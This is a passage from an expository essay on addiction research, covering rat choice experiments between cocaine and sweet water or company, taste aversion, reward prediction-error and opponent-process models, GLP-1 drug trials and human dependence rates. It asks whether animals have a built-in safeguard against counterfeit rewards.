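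*Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues, 2010) points out that this method cannot classify more than a third of rats as addicted, however the rats behave. The 17% is therefore a poor estimate of how common addiction is in rats. But the experiment does show that the three tendencies go together. If they were unrelated, only about one rat in 27, or two of the 58, would be in the top third for all three.

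Some invertebrates take drugs, as mammals do. Van Staaden and Huber (2019), in *Invertebrate Models of Natural and Drug-Sensitive Reward*, describe roundworms that expose themselves to cocaine and nicotine, and crayfish that take amphetamine. They think plants evolved compounds such as nicotine and morphine partly to disrupt learning in insects. In their view, insects that became less sensitive to these compounds would also lose initiative and make worse decisions. They argue that this trade-off is likely but don't measure its size. It is one reason why selection might not have removed sensitivity to drugs, even in animals that eat drug-producing plants.

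### Cocaine or sweet water

If rats press a lever for cocaine in an otherwise empty box, this shows only that they prefer cocaine to nothing. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave 43 rats a choice between a lever that delivered 0.25 mg of cocaine intravenously and one that gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day for 15 days, the rats tried each lever twice and then made eight choices, ten minutes apart. They preferred saccharin from the second day, and in the end 94% of rats favoured it.

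Thirst did not explain the rats' preference for saccharin, because they chose cocaine over plain water. Raising the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, did not make them prefer it to saccharin. Cocaine takes about six seconds to act and saccharin less than two, but when Lenoir and colleagues delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, most rats still chose it. The researchers also tested 11 rats that had taken cocaine for six hours a day over 18 days and had more than tripled their daily intake. None of these rats preferred cocaine once saccharin was available.

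Cantin and colleagues reviewed five years of such experiments and found that only 16 of 184 rats preferred cocaine to saccharin. Even among the rats that had previously used the most cocaine, fewer than 15% preferred it. When the researchers kept three of the cocaine-preferring rats hungry and replaced the saccharin with sugar, which would have fed them, all three still chose cocaine.

Results with other animals and drugs are less reassuring. Lenoir and colleagues acknowledge that most monkeys in earlier studies preferred high doses of cocaine to dry food, even when they were losing a lot of weight. Some of those studies favoured cocaine by requiring ten times as many presses for food. But in one experiment that required the same number of presses for each, every monkey preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a sugar pellet. Lenoir's laboratory reported in 2013 that long access to heroin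 made rats choose it more often over sweet water, so the result for cocaine doesn't hold equally for all drugs.

Cantin and colleagues also found that how hard a rat works for a reward can be a poor measure of preference. When they kept raising the number of presses required for each reward, 29 rats met a requirement about twice as high for cocaine as for sweet water. Yet most of the same rats chose sweet water when they could have only one. Cocaine is a stimulant, and it was making them press more. When the researchers added a ten-minute pause after each reward, another group of 23 rats worked about equally hard for both. Animals that press rapidly for brain stimulation may likewise value it less than their pressing suggests.

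### Company instead of drugs

In 2018 Marco Venniro, Yavin Shaham and colleagues trained rats to take methamphetamine or heroin, then let them choose between a dose and a minute with another rat. The partner was often a former cagemate. *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* explains that the experimenters first housed the rats in pairs, then had one of each pair take the drug and used the other as its partner. The rats, including those that scored high on measures of addiction, almost always chose company.

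*What does a dollar mean to you?* describes a later experiment by Venniro and colleagues in which rats chose between cocaine and a companion. Every rat chose the companion each time, except when the experimenters delayed the meeting considerably or punished the rat for choosing the companion.

Rats can also prefer company to cocaine in experiments that don't involve pressing a lever. Zernig, Kummer and Prast (2013), in *Dyadic Social Interaction as an Alternative Reward to Cocaine*, used a place-preference test, which measures how long an animal stays in a compartment where it previously received a reward. They took care to exclude sexual attraction and differences in rank. According to *Friend of the Devil*, rats in experiments of this kind switched their preference from the compartment where they had received cocaine to the one where they had met another rat.

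### Rat Park

The best-known experiment on how company affects drug use is Rat Park, which Bruce Alexander and colleagues ran at Simon Fraser University in Canada in the late 1970s. They housed 16 to 20 rats of both sexes together in an enclosure with about 200 times the floor area of a standard cage. Other rats lived alone in cages. Both groups could drink plain water or a morphine solution with sugar to hide the bitter taste. In one condition, caged males drank 19 times as much morphine as males in Rat Park.

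According to Alexander, rats in Rat Park began to drink the sweet morphine solution when he added naloxone, which blocks the effects of opioids. If so, they had been avoiding the morphine's effects and not just its taste, which makes this result more relevant to counterfeit reward than the difference between the groups. The rats might have disliked the drug because it interfered with playing, mating and fighting, an ordinary effect of sedation in a busy colony. They might also have been responding to false pleasure, but the experiment does not separate these explanations.

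Later researchers had trouble repeating the main result. In 1996 Bruce Petrie found that rats in cages and in an enclosure like Rat Park both drank less morphine than the original caged rats had, and he suggested that genetic differences between the stocks of rats were responsible. Bozarth, Murray and Wise reported in 1989 that isolation could affect how much heroin rats injected, but that rats living in groups also took heroin and cocaine. Company evidently does not make a drug unrewarding, and their experiment tests this better than the drinking experiments did because injection removes the problem of taste.

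Housing does affect drug use in other experiments. *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors* concludes that social isolation and defeat by other animals generally increase later use of cocaine, heroin, amphetamine and alcohol, while rewarding social contact can protect even rats that have used drugs for a long time. The failed replications do not refute this wider conclusion, but they undermine the popular claim that rats with good lives refuse drugs.

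### Rejection or competition?

*Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* says that most animals "recoil from drug rewards" when they have more options. The choice experiments don't support a claim that strong, because an animal that chooses another reward over a drug may still find the drug rewarding.

Cantin and colleagues came closest to testing whether rats reject cocaine as a false reward or simply prefer saccharin-sweetened water. Cocaine always required two lever presses, while the number required for saccharin rose from two to 32. At about 16 presses for saccharin, 11 rats chose the two rewards equally often. At 32, 10 of the 11 preferred cocaine. They completed as many trials as before, so they had not lost interest in the levers. If the rats had been rejecting cocaine as a false reward, they should have pressed less or kept choosing saccharin, but they switched to cocaine when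 saccharin took more work.

The experimenters could also weaken the saccharin until rats valued it about as much as cocaine. With 10 rats, this happened at 0.0016%, less than a hundredth of the usual concentration. Rats seem to rank cocaine on the same scale as other rewards, somewhere near the bottom. Venniro's rats behaved similarly when a companion became slow or painful to reach.

A partial safeguard might lower the value of cocaine without eliminating it. Lenoir and colleagues compared 18 earlier papers and found that cocaine raises dopamine in the rat's reward system far more than sweet drinks do, yet rats prefer sweet drinks. One could interpret this gap as the brain discounting false rewards, but Lenoir and colleagues offer simpler explanations. Dopamine receptors may respond less when there is too much dopamine, or sweetness may act more strongly on the brain's own opioids. Cocaine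 also activates stress pathways, and during sampling, rats new to it took about 48 seconds to press its lever, compared with 6 seconds for saccharin. Rats that had used cocaine heavily hesitated much less but still preferred saccharin, so stress cannot be the whole explanation.

Saccharin tastes sweet but provides no calories, so the rats were turning down one counterfeit reward for another. This is the biggest problem with interpreting these results as evidence of a safeguard. Rats even accept a counterfeit of companionship. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* reports that rats would work for artificial stimulation of the neurons that had become active when they met younger rats.

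### Checking sugar for calories

Some animals can detect when a food is less nutritious than it tastes. *A Fly’s Eye View of Natural and Drug Reward* (Lowenstein and Velazquez-Ulloa, 2018) reviews experiments that offered fruit flies two sugars, one sweeter and the other more nutritious. The flies first chose the sweeter sugar but came to favour the more nutritious one, within minutes in one experiment and after 12 hours in another. Hungry flies switched sooner. Certain neurons in the fly's brain respond only to sugars they can take in and break down, which gives the fly evidence that doesn't depend on taste. Even mutant flies that could not taste sugar came to prefer it after starving for five hours.

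This comes close to the ideal test of a safeguard, in which an animal tries two attractive things and keeps choosing only the one that benefits it. But the check is too narrow to apply to cocaine, which contains nothing for it to measure.

Mammals have a similar ability, but it is easy to defeat. In *Nesfatin-1 decreases the motivational and rewarding value of food*, eight well-fed mice could choose between sucrose and sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, and took 81.7% of their drink from the sucrose bottle. When every third lick at the sucralose bottle also triggered laser stimulation of dopamine neurons, the share of sucrose fell to 19.9%. When plain water replaced the sucralose, the laser reduced that share only to 53.3%, so the two counterfeits, sweetness without calories and direct stimulation, were much more effective together.

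Rats can choose wrongly even in a simple comparison between a calorie-free sweetener and a sugar. *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion* reports an experiment in which 15 rats on restricted food chose between saccharin and glucose. Within ten days they preferred saccharin, and they continued to do so as the experimenters doubled the glucose from 4% to 8%. Ten of the rats had damage to a small brain region, but the other five made the same choice. The saccharin may have tasted much sweeter. If so, the rats followed the stronger signal even though they needed calories.

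### Learning to avoid a taste

Conditioned taste aversion, the learned avoidance of a taste that came before illness, is the broadest defence found in animal experiments. It works even against poisons that the animal's ancestors never encountered. Researchers often produce it with lithium chloride, a salt that makes rats ill. The effect is strongest for unfamiliar tastes, which makes sense because a food that has been safe many times is less likely to be the cause.

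Drugs of abuse can have this effect too. In 1976 Roy Wise, Robert Yokel and Harriet de Wit studied rats that pressed a lever for intravenous amphetamine or apomorphine, which acts on dopamine receptors. They gave the rats a new flavour to drink before a session. The rats later avoided the flavour but kept pressing for the drug. The next year, White, Sklar and Amit had rats run down an alley to food and injected them with morphine after they ate. Over repeated trials the rats ran faster to the food but ate less of it.

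The rats appeared to recognise that the drug was bad for them but want it anyway. Garcia's rats had connected nausea with a flavour but not with a light or noise. In the same way, a drug with both pleasant and unpleasant effects could make the flavour repulsive while the lever stayed attractive. If so, the rat's defence works but makes it avoid the flavour instead of the drug. Lenoir and colleagues guarded against this in their own experiment by always offering cocaine before saccharin in the sampling trials, so the rats would not learn to avoid the sweet taste because a drug followed it.

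The drug may not feel unpleasant at all. Patricia Grigson proposed in 1997 that rats drink less of the flavoured liquid because it is a poor reward compared with the drug they have learned to expect. On her account, the avoidance reflects how much they value the drug, which is the opposite of a safeguard.

Linda Parker's experiments also cast doubt on the idea that the rats feel sick. Rats respond to a taste that has been paired with lithium chloride by gaping, a mouth movement that resembles retching. If the taste has been paired with amphetamine, cocaine or morphine, they avoid it but don't gape. Parker suggested that rats treat a sudden unfamiliar change in their bodies as a sign of danger, whether or not it is pleasant. Such caution is useful to rats because they cannot vomit.

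Of these explanations, Parker's is the closest to a general defence. A reaction to strange internal states would cover drugs our ancestors never encountered, including ones that felt wonderful. But it would not distinguish a new medicine from a new poison, because both are unfamiliar. Ilene Bernstein found in 1978 that children who ate an unusual flavour of ice cream before chemotherapy tended to refuse it later, although the ice cream was harmless and the treatment was meant to save their lives.

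Taste avoidance may still limit drug use a little. Fischer rats learn to avoid a taste paired with morphine more strongly than Lewis rats do, and Lewis rats take morphine more readily. The strains may differ in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The defence has large gaps. Like bitter taste, it does little against injected or inhaled drugs. Earlier doses of a drug weaken the avoidance, so it fades as drug use becomes a habit. It also hardly affects the desire to press the lever, and lever pressing is the behaviour that would have to change.

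The effect may not work the same way in humans. Parker and her colleagues repeated the experiment in 2002 with house musk shrews, which can vomit, as humans can. The shrews came to prefer tastes they had experienced before receiving amphetamine or morphine.

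## The brain's own limits on reward

Some of the restraint that people and animals show with drugs may come from general limits on reward, such as tolerance and satiety. The brain also learns less from a reward it already expects. If such limits keep most drug use moderate, we don't need a general safeguard to explain why most users never become addicted. But drugs can also act on the mechanisms behind these limits, and tolerance can lead people to take more.

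### Learning from surprise

Dopamine neurons respond mainly to rewards that are better than expected. *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction* (Keiflin and Janak, 2015) describes this pattern in monkeys, rats and mice. An unexpected sweet drink makes the neurons fire in a burst. After a light has preceded the drink many times, the neurons burst at the light and respond little to the drink itself. If the drink then doesn't come, they fire less than they do at rest.

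This pattern closely matches a quantity from computer science, the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V(s) is the reward the animal expected in its previous situation s, and V(s′) is the further reward it expects in its new situation s′. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. After each step the animal adds a fraction of δ to its old estimate, V(s).

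Suppose a light always comes before a drink of juice worth 10 units, nothing follows the juice, and the animal adds half of each error to its estimate of the light's value. For simplicity, γ is 1. The first drink is a complete surprise, so δ is 10 and the value of the light rises from 0 to 5. The second drink produces an error of 5, and the value rises to 7.5. By the tenth drink the error is about 0.02 and learning has practically stopped.

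Prediction error therefore limits the value that a reward can give to the things associated with it. It doesn't distinguish genuine rewards from counterfeit ones, because r and the expectation of r both come from the reward signal. If a calorie-free sweetener tasted as good as the juice, the light would again reach a value of 10, and the prediction error would fall to zero despite the missing calories.

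An artificial error signal is enough to cause learning. In an experiment that Keiflin and Janak describe, rats learned that a sound predicted sugar. The experimenters then switched on a light together with the sound. Rats normally learn little about the light because the sound already predicts the sugar, an effect called blocking. But when the experimenters used a laser to stimulate dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats learned about the light as well. Stimulation between trials did not produce this learning.

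### A surprise that never wears off

Many addictive drugs raise dopamine by chemical means, whether or not the user expects them. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, worked out what this would do to learning. He added a term D for the dopamine that comes directly from the drug:

δ = max[r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D]

The error can then never fall below D, no matter how well the user predicts the drug's effects. The table continues the juice example with a drug that has the same ordinary reward of 10 and a D of 2.

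| Experience | Juice: error | Juice: value afterwards | Drug: error | Drug: value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| 2nd | 5 | 7.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 3rd | 2.5 | 8.75 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 4th | 1.25 | 9.4 | 2 | 11.5 |
| 10th | 0.02 | 10 | 2 | 17.5 |
| 20th | Almost 0 | 10 | 2 | 27.5 |

The value grows without limit only under the strong assumption that expectation can't cancel any of the drug's contribution. If the drug instead added 2 to each error, the value would level off at 12, as it would for a slightly better juice.

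In Redish's simulations, D was only 2.5% of the ordinary reward, but it changed behaviour over hundreds of choices. The agent increasingly chose the drug over other rewards, although it could still switch to a large enough alternative. As the price rose, drug choices fell about half as steeply as choices of natural rewards. Redish suggests this could explain why vouchers for abstinence help some people with addictions but don't work completely, and he expects them to work best early on.

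Redish thinks it highly unlikely that value really grows without bound. He tried a version of his model in which each dose makes all dopamine signals 1% less effective, so that after 100 doses both food and drugs would have about 37% of their original effect. Values then stayed finite, but the agent otherwise behaved much as before and still preferred the drug.

Dopamine measurements support part of the model. According to Keiflin and Janak, the dopamine response to food fades as rats come to expect it, whereas cocaine keeps producing bursts of dopamine long after the rats have learned the task. However, these bursts begin after a delay and continue for some time, so they aren't clearly tied to any one action. The laser experiment showed that a teaching signal has to arrive at the right moment to be useful.

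The original model also doesn't easily explain why some people keep using a drug they don't think is worth taking, because it assumes that users value the drug above their other options. Keiflin and Janak describe a later model, by Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2013), in which different brain circuits assign value at different levels. The decision to have a cigarette can have a low value while reaching for the packet has a high one. If that is right, even a safeguard that lowered the value of deciding to smoke might not stop someone from reaching for the packet.

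### Does cocaine prevent blocking?

Redish predicted that blocking would not occur with drugs such as cocaine. If every dose produces a positive error, an animal should keep learning about new signals even when an old one already predicts the drug. Leigh Panlilio, Eric Thorndike and Charles Schindler tested this in 2007 with rats that gave themselves cocaine, and found that blocking did occur.

In *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) question whether cocaine was a fair test. Cocaine can reduce the firing of dopamine neurons, so it may not imitate a brief error signal. Nicotine excites these neurons more directly. But Keiflin and Janak cite recordings from awake rats in which cocaine made dopamine neurons fire in more bursts, which weakens the objection.

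Jaffe and colleagues repeated the test with 134 rats, using either food or intravenous nicotine as the reward. For 10 days, half of the rats in each condition received the reward with a first signal, and the other half received the two separately. For the next four days, all the rats received the reward with a second signal. The rats could then press a lever that switched on the second signal, or another lever that did nothing. If they had learned nothing, about 50% of their presses should be on the lever that switched on the signal.

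When the reward was food, rats learned less about a second signal if the first had already predicted the reward, an effect called blocking. They made 59% of their presses on the lever for the second signal in that case, and 69% otherwise. With nicotine, the figures were 57% and 55%, so there was no sign of blocking. But even the rats in the 55% group, which had no earlier signal to block their learning, hardly learned about the second signal, so the experiment could not have detected blocking with nicotine.

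Jaffe and colleagues then looked only at the rats that had responded most to the first signal. In the seven nicotine rats, the share of presses fell from 91% for the first signal to 74% for the second, a drop that was not statistically significant. In the eight food rats, it fell from 92% to 66%. With only seven rats, a real decline can easily fail to reach significance. Choosing the animals with the highest first scores also makes some decline likely by chance, so these results add little support to the model.

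Panlilio's result is stronger evidence against a large D than a small one. If D were only a fortieth of the ordinary reward, as in Redish's simulations, rats would learn about the second signal so slowly that a short experiment would appear to show blocking. But a small D makes the model harder to test, and even rats with long histories of cocaine use mostly preferred saccharin, so cocaine's value did not appear to grow steadily.

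Lucas, Mokri and colleagues (2009) changed Redish's model so that long exposure to cocaine also reduces sensitivity to reward. They added a threshold that a reward must exceed to produce a positive error, and this threshold rises with cocaine use. Their version predicts that cocaine will show blocking. It also makes tolerance part of the explanation of addiction, whereas Redish's original model showed that addiction could, in principle, develop without it.

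### The opposing reaction

In 1974 the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed that the brain counteracts any strong emotion, pleasant or unpleasant. In their opponent-process theory, a primary reaction begins quickly and lasts about as long as its cause. An opposing reaction starts later, pulls feeling back towards neutral, and outlasts the cause. With repetition the opposing reaction becomes stronger and begins sooner, while the primary reaction hardly changes.

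The theory also covers experiences other than drug use. Novice parachutists are often terrified during a jump and dazed after landing. Experienced ones feel only mild anxiety before the jump and exhilaration for hours afterwards. Ducklings that have become attached to a moving object give distress calls when an experimenter takes it away. In Mark Starr's 1978 experiment, these calls increased over repeated separations if each lasted one minute, but not if each lasted five. The timing of the exposures evidently affects how strong the opposing reaction becomes.

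A made-up example shows how this reaction can limit pleasure and also promote drug use. Suppose a dose produces a primary reaction of +10.

| | Opposing reaction | Feeling during the drug | Feeling after it wears off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dose | 2 | +8 | −2 | 10 |
| After many doses | 8 | +2 | −8 | 10 |

The experienced user gets a quarter of the original pleasure from a dose, +2 instead of +8. Without a dose, a beginner feels neutral, but the experienced user feels −8, at least until the opposing reaction fades. Taking the drug is therefore 8 better than abstaining for the beginner and 10 better for the experienced user, who enjoys it less. To get back to +8, the experienced user would need a dose with a primary reaction of 16, which would then provoke a stronger opposing reaction.

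The first coffee of the morning can seem more beneficial than it is, because it partly relieves withdrawal from earlier coffee. Heroin withdrawal is far worse, and another dose relieves it within minutes.

George Koob and Michel Le Moal developed this idea into an account of addiction. In their view, heavy use weakens the brain's reward systems and also activates an "antireward" system, which includes stress chemicals such as corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF). People first take a drug for pleasure, then increasingly to escape the distress it has caused. Koob and Le Moal argue that the brain doesn't fully return to its old balance between doses, so each cycle starts from a lower mood.

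Researchers can measure this loss of reward in rats by finding the weakest electrical brain stimulation that a rat will work for. A rise in this threshold means the rat has become less sensitive to reward. In *Persistent Anhedonia After Intermittent Long-Access Nicotine Self-Administration in Rats*, rats could take nicotine for 23 hours at a time, three times a week. Stopping nicotine did not change their thresholds in the first four weeks, but it raised them in weeks 5 and 7. A drug that blocks nicotine's receptors also raised the thresholds. The rats had therefore become less sensitive to a reward unrelated to nicotine.

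Human results partly agree. The Neuroscience News article *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System* reports a study in which people with cocaine addiction had weaker prediction-error signals in two brain regions. The difference came from their response to the rewards they received, not from their expectations. This comparison can't establish whether cocaine weakened the signals or people with weak signals were more likely to become addicted.

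Evidence from rats links a weakened signal more directly with taking more of the drug. Rats that have access to cocaine for many hours a day tend to take more and more of it. In experiments that Ingo Willuhn and colleagues published in 2014, the brief dopamine signals that accompanied drug-seeking shrank as the rats' intake rose. Giving the rats a chemical that the brain turns into dopamine restored the signals and reduced cocaine use. This fits the idea that animals take more to make up for a weaker signal, and it is hard to reconcile with Redish's unchanging surge.

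Koob and Le Moal's theory has had less success as a guide to treatment. If CRF caused much of the distress that leads people back to alcohol, blocking it should reduce craving. Two small trials of CRF-blocking drugs in people with alcohol dependence, published in 2015 and 2016, found no such effect. Many people also relapse months after acute withdrawal ends, although a slower change in mood might last that long.

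### Predicting the next dose

The brain can predict what the body will need and adjust it in advance, a process Sterling (2018), in *Predictive regulation and human design*, calls allostasis. For example, the brain raises blood pressure when it expects effort or stress. This works well for short periods, but if the pressure stays high for years, the arteries thicken and stiffen, and then they need more pressure to carry the same amount of blood. Sterling thinks reward circuits adapt to drugs in a similar way and come to require higher doses.

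Tolerance also depends on prediction. In 1982 Shepard Siegel and colleagues gave rats increasing doses of heroin in one room and then a very large dose. The large dose killed 32% of the rats given it in the usual room, 64% of those given it in a different room, and 96% of rats that had never had heroin. In the usual room, the rats' bodies had apparently prepared for the drug. The same preparation may cause discomfort and craving when a person returns to a place where they used to take heroin but doesn't take any.

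The rats' bodies predicted the disturbance heroin would cause and how to oppose it, regardless of whether the drug did them any good. A patient who takes morphine for severe pain can also develop tolerance, even though the relief is a real benefit. The mechanism therefore lacks the information a safeguard would need to distinguish counterfeit rewards from real ones.

Keramati and Gutkin's (2014) theory of homeostatic reinforcement learning combines learning with the regulation of the body. It defines reward as movement towards a set point, the internal state that the body tries to maintain. Water is therefore rewarding to a thirsty animal and unpleasant to one that has drunk too much. Suppose that discomfort equals the square of the distance from the set point. The reward from a dose is then the amount by which it reduces discomfort:

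reward = (distance before)² − (distance after)²

If an animal is at a level of 80 with a set point of 100, and each dose adds 10, the first dose cuts its distance to the set point from 20 to 10. Reward is the drop in squared distance, so this dose has a reward of 400 − 100 = 300. The second dose brings the animal to its set point and has a reward of 100. The third overshoots and has a reward of −100, so the animal stops after two doses without needing a separate rule for satiety.

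If long-term cocaine use raises the set point, the same calculation predicts escalating use. With a set point of 120, the first four doses from a level of 80 have rewards of 700, 500, 300 and 100. The third dose, once unpleasant, is now worth taking, and the brake stops the animal after four doses instead of two.

This theory comes closer than Redish's to tying reward to real need. A hungry animal values food because food would correct a shortage. However, the animal has to estimate how much the food will help from taste and other cues before its body absorbs it, so a false cue still produces a false reward. The theory also treats the set point as correct by definition, so a drug that moves the set point creates a need that the same drug meets.

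### Satiety and GLP-1 drugs

Satiety depends on many signals. During a meal, the stomach stretches and the gut releases hormones, including glucagon-like peptide-1 (GLP-1), which slows how quickly the stomach empties and acts on the brain to reduce appetite. Sterling points out that signals from the liver, muscle, fat and bone also contribute, and that wild animals tend not to overeat. Injected heroin doesn't fill the stomach, so it triggers few of these signals.

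Semaglutide and similar drugs mimic GLP-1, and the effect of one injection usually lasts about a week. Trials in people with addictions can test whether a stronger satiety signal also reduces drug use. Christian Hendershot and colleagues (2025) gave weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo to 48 adults with alcohol use disorder who were not seeking treatment. The semaglutide dose was 0.25 mg for the first four weeks, 0.5 mg for the next four and 1 mg in the ninth week.

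In a laboratory session after treatment, people on semaglutide drank less alcohol than those on placebo. In daily life they also reported less craving and had fewer drinks on the days they drank. But the treatment had no significant effect on how many days they drank or on their average drinks per day over the whole period. People drank about as often but stopped sooner, roughly as one would expect from satiety. Among the 13 participants who smoked, those on semaglutide also cut down more on cigarettes.

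Other trials have had mixed results. Mette Klausen and colleagues (2022) tested exenatide, an older GLP-1 drug, for alcohol use disorder. Luba Yammine and colleagues (2021) tested it for smoking, and Gustavo Angarita and colleagues (2021) for cocaine use. Sophia Lengsfeld and colleagues (2023) tested dulaglutide, another GLP-1 drug, for smoking.

| Substance and trial | People | Treatment | Result |
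|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol (Hendershot) | 48 | Semaglutide, up to 1 mg a week for 9 weeks | Fewer drinks per drinking day, but no significant change in drinking days |
| Alcohol (Klausen) | 127 | Exenatide, 2 mg a week for 26 weeks, with therapy | No significant difference in heavy drinking days |
| Tobacco (Yammine) | 84 | Exenatide, 2 mg a week for 6 weeks, with nicotine patches | 46% abstinent, compared with 27% on placebo |
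| Tobacco (Lengsfeld) | 255 | Dulaglutide, 1.5 mg a week for 12 weeks, with varenicline | 63% abstinent, compared with 65% on placebo |
| Cocaine (Angarita) | 13 | One small dose of exenatide before a session | No reduction in cocaine use |

The larger trials for alcohol and tobacco found no overall benefit, but they used older drugs than semaglutide. Lengsfeld's participants also all received varenicline, an effective treatment that left less room for improvement. Angarita's trial was too small and brief to rule out an effect on cocaine use. In Klausen's trial, patients with obesity seemed to drink less on exenatide, while lean patients seemed to do worse. Differences between small subgroups often arise by chance, so the Copenhagen group designed another trial, of semaglutide at up to 2.4 mg a week for 26 weeks, in 108 people with both obesity and alcohol use disorder.

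Medical records suggest a wider effect. Yan Xie, Taeyoung Choi and Ziyad Al-Aly (2025) studied American veterans with diabetes and found that those who took GLP-1 drugs were roughly 10 to 15% less likely to be diagnosed with alcohol, cannabis, stimulant or opioid use disorders than those on other treatments. But doctors don't prescribe these drugs at random, and the patients who take them may differ from the others in ways that weren't recorded.

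If trials confirmed an effect across several substances, that would be better evidence for a shared brake than for a general safeguard, because GLP-1 drugs also reduce the intake of real food. In a 2017 study by John Blundell and colleagues, 30 people with obesity ate 24% fewer calories during test meals after 12 weeks on semaglutide than after a placebo. They particularly lost interest in fatty foods, which their ancestors would usually have done well to eat. GLP-1 drugs can also cause nausea, and people may drink less simply because they feel slightly sick.

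Satiety does include a partial check on whether food contains calories. Certain neurons in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, fire when a mouse is hungry. In 2017 Zhenwei Su, Amber Alhadeff and Nicholas Betley reported that these neurons became quieter when mice ate, but stayed quiet only if the food contained calories. A calorie-free gel quieted them briefly. Like the sugar-sensing neurons of fruit flies, this system detects one particular benefit.

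Drugs can defeat even this check. Alhadeff and colleagues reported in 2019 that alcohol and calorie-free drugs quietened the hunger neurons of mice. The drugs acted by a different route from food. Fat needed the vagus nerve, which connects the gut with the brain, while alcohol did not. The brain thus receives some information that could distinguish a drug from a meal, but the hunger neurons respond to both as though the animal had eaten. General brakes can distinguish a surprise from an expected reward, an early dose from a late one, and an empty stomach from a full one. These differences often matter for fitness, but they would be the same for a counterfeit reward.

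## How people use drugs, become addicted and stop

Nesse has remarked that the main puzzle about substance abuse is why it is so limited. Satiety and tolerance explain some of the restraint, but they don't explain why people stop after years of heavy use, often without treatment. A general safeguard could explain this, but so could jobs, children, prices and the fear of prison, which all help to predict who stops.

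### How many users become dependent

Anthony, Warner and Kessler (1994), in *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants*, analysed interviews with 8,098 Americans aged 15 to 54. They counted people as dependent if they had ever had at least three of nine symptoms, such as withdrawal or failed attempts to cut down, for a month or repeatedly over a longer time. For each drug, they calculated the share of dependent people among everyone who had taken it at least once outside medical treatment. Most users of each drug had never been dependent, although the figure for heroin comes from only about 120 users.

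*Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (Lopez-Quintero, Pérez de los Cobos and colleagues, 2010) uses a survey from 2001–2002 to estimate the risk of dependence within ten years of first use and over a lifetime. The reference site Drug Policy Facts reproduces its figures. *Probability and Correlates of Dependence Among Regular Users* (Cougle, Hakes and colleagues, 2016) uses the same survey to estimate how many of the people who had used a drug at least weekly in the past year were dependent in that year.

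| Substance | Anyone who ever used it (Anthony) | Within 10 years of first use (Lopez-Quintero) | Over a lifetime (Lopez-Quintero) | Weekly users in the past year (Cougle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 31.9% | 15.6% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Heroin | 23.1% | – | – | – |
| Cocaine | 16.7% | 14.8% | 20.9% | 49.9% |
| Alcohol | 15.4% | 11.0% | 22.7% | 11.0% |
| Cannabis | 9.1% | 5.9% | 8.9% | 17.0% |

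The two lifetime figures for tobacco differ partly because the surveys counted different people as users. Three quarters of Anthony's sample had tried tobacco, but only about 37% of the later survey's sample counted as nicotine users, so the later survey must have left out most people who had smoked just a few cigarettes. For cocaine, the rate triples if we count only weekly users, but there were only 58 of them, and they are a selected group because people who disliked cocaine had already dropped out.

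Another problem is that people may forget past disorders, so Anthony's rates may be too low. Cougle and colleagues cite research in which repeated interviews over several years found about twice as many psychiatric disorders, including alcohol and cannabis dependence, as a single interview about the past.

Newer surveys are hard to compare with these because the diagnosis has changed. Since 2013 American psychiatrists have diagnosed a "substance use disorder" in anyone with at least two of 11 symptoms, which includes many mild cases. In the 2024 national survey, close to a third of people who had used cannabis in the past year met this standard, while Cougle's figure for dependence among past-year users in 2001–2002 was 8%. Stronger cannabis and more frequent use may have contributed to the increase, but the looser definition alone would have raised the rate.

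Fentanyl makes the old figures for heroin a poor guide to opioids today. It is roughly 50 times as potent as heroin, and dealers often sell it as heroin or in fake pills, so users may not know they have taken it. Fentanyl and similar drugs killed more than 70,000 Americans in 2023. Household surveys leave out people who have died, people in prison and most people living on the street. A drug that kills many users soon after they become dependent could therefore appear less addictive in these surveys than it is.

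Drugs that people have used for longer don't obviously have lower dependence rates. Tobacco, which people have used for at least 12,000 years, has the highest lifetime rate in the table. Inhalants such as petrol and spray paint had the lowest rate in Anthony's survey, 3.7%, although most are products of modern industry. This is only weak evidence against narrow aversions, because tobacco is also cheap, legal and easy to use all day, and most people's ancestors had no contact with it until a few centuries ago.

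Many drug users in Anthony's figures never became dependent, as we would expect if a safeguard made them lose interest after a few samples. But the figures don't show how many did lose interest, because they group someone who took cocaine once at a party with someone who has enjoyed it every New Year's Eve for a decade.

### Heroin in Vietnam

In 1971 two members of Congress returned from Vietnam and claimed that 10–15% of American servicemen there were addicted to heroin. President Nixon's government began testing soldiers' urine before they flew home, and made anyone who tested positive stay two more weeks for detoxification. It also commissioned the sociologist Lee Robins to follow the men after their return. Her team studied a random sample of 450 enlisted men and another 450 who had tested positive, and interviewed about 95% of them 8 to 12 months later.

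*Lee Robins’ studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) reports that 34% of a random sample of veterans had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20% had used opiates heavily enough to have withdrawal symptoms for at least two days. After they came home, 10% used heroin and just under 1% became addicted again. At a follow-up three years after their service, 2% were addicted, and 5% had been addicted at some point since their return.

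The 1% figure covers all the veterans. Robins also reported that only about 5% of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam became addicted again in the first year, which is a better measure of the chance of relapse. This was still far below what doctors expected. In American follow-up studies of the time, more than 90% of treated heroin addicts were using again within a year.

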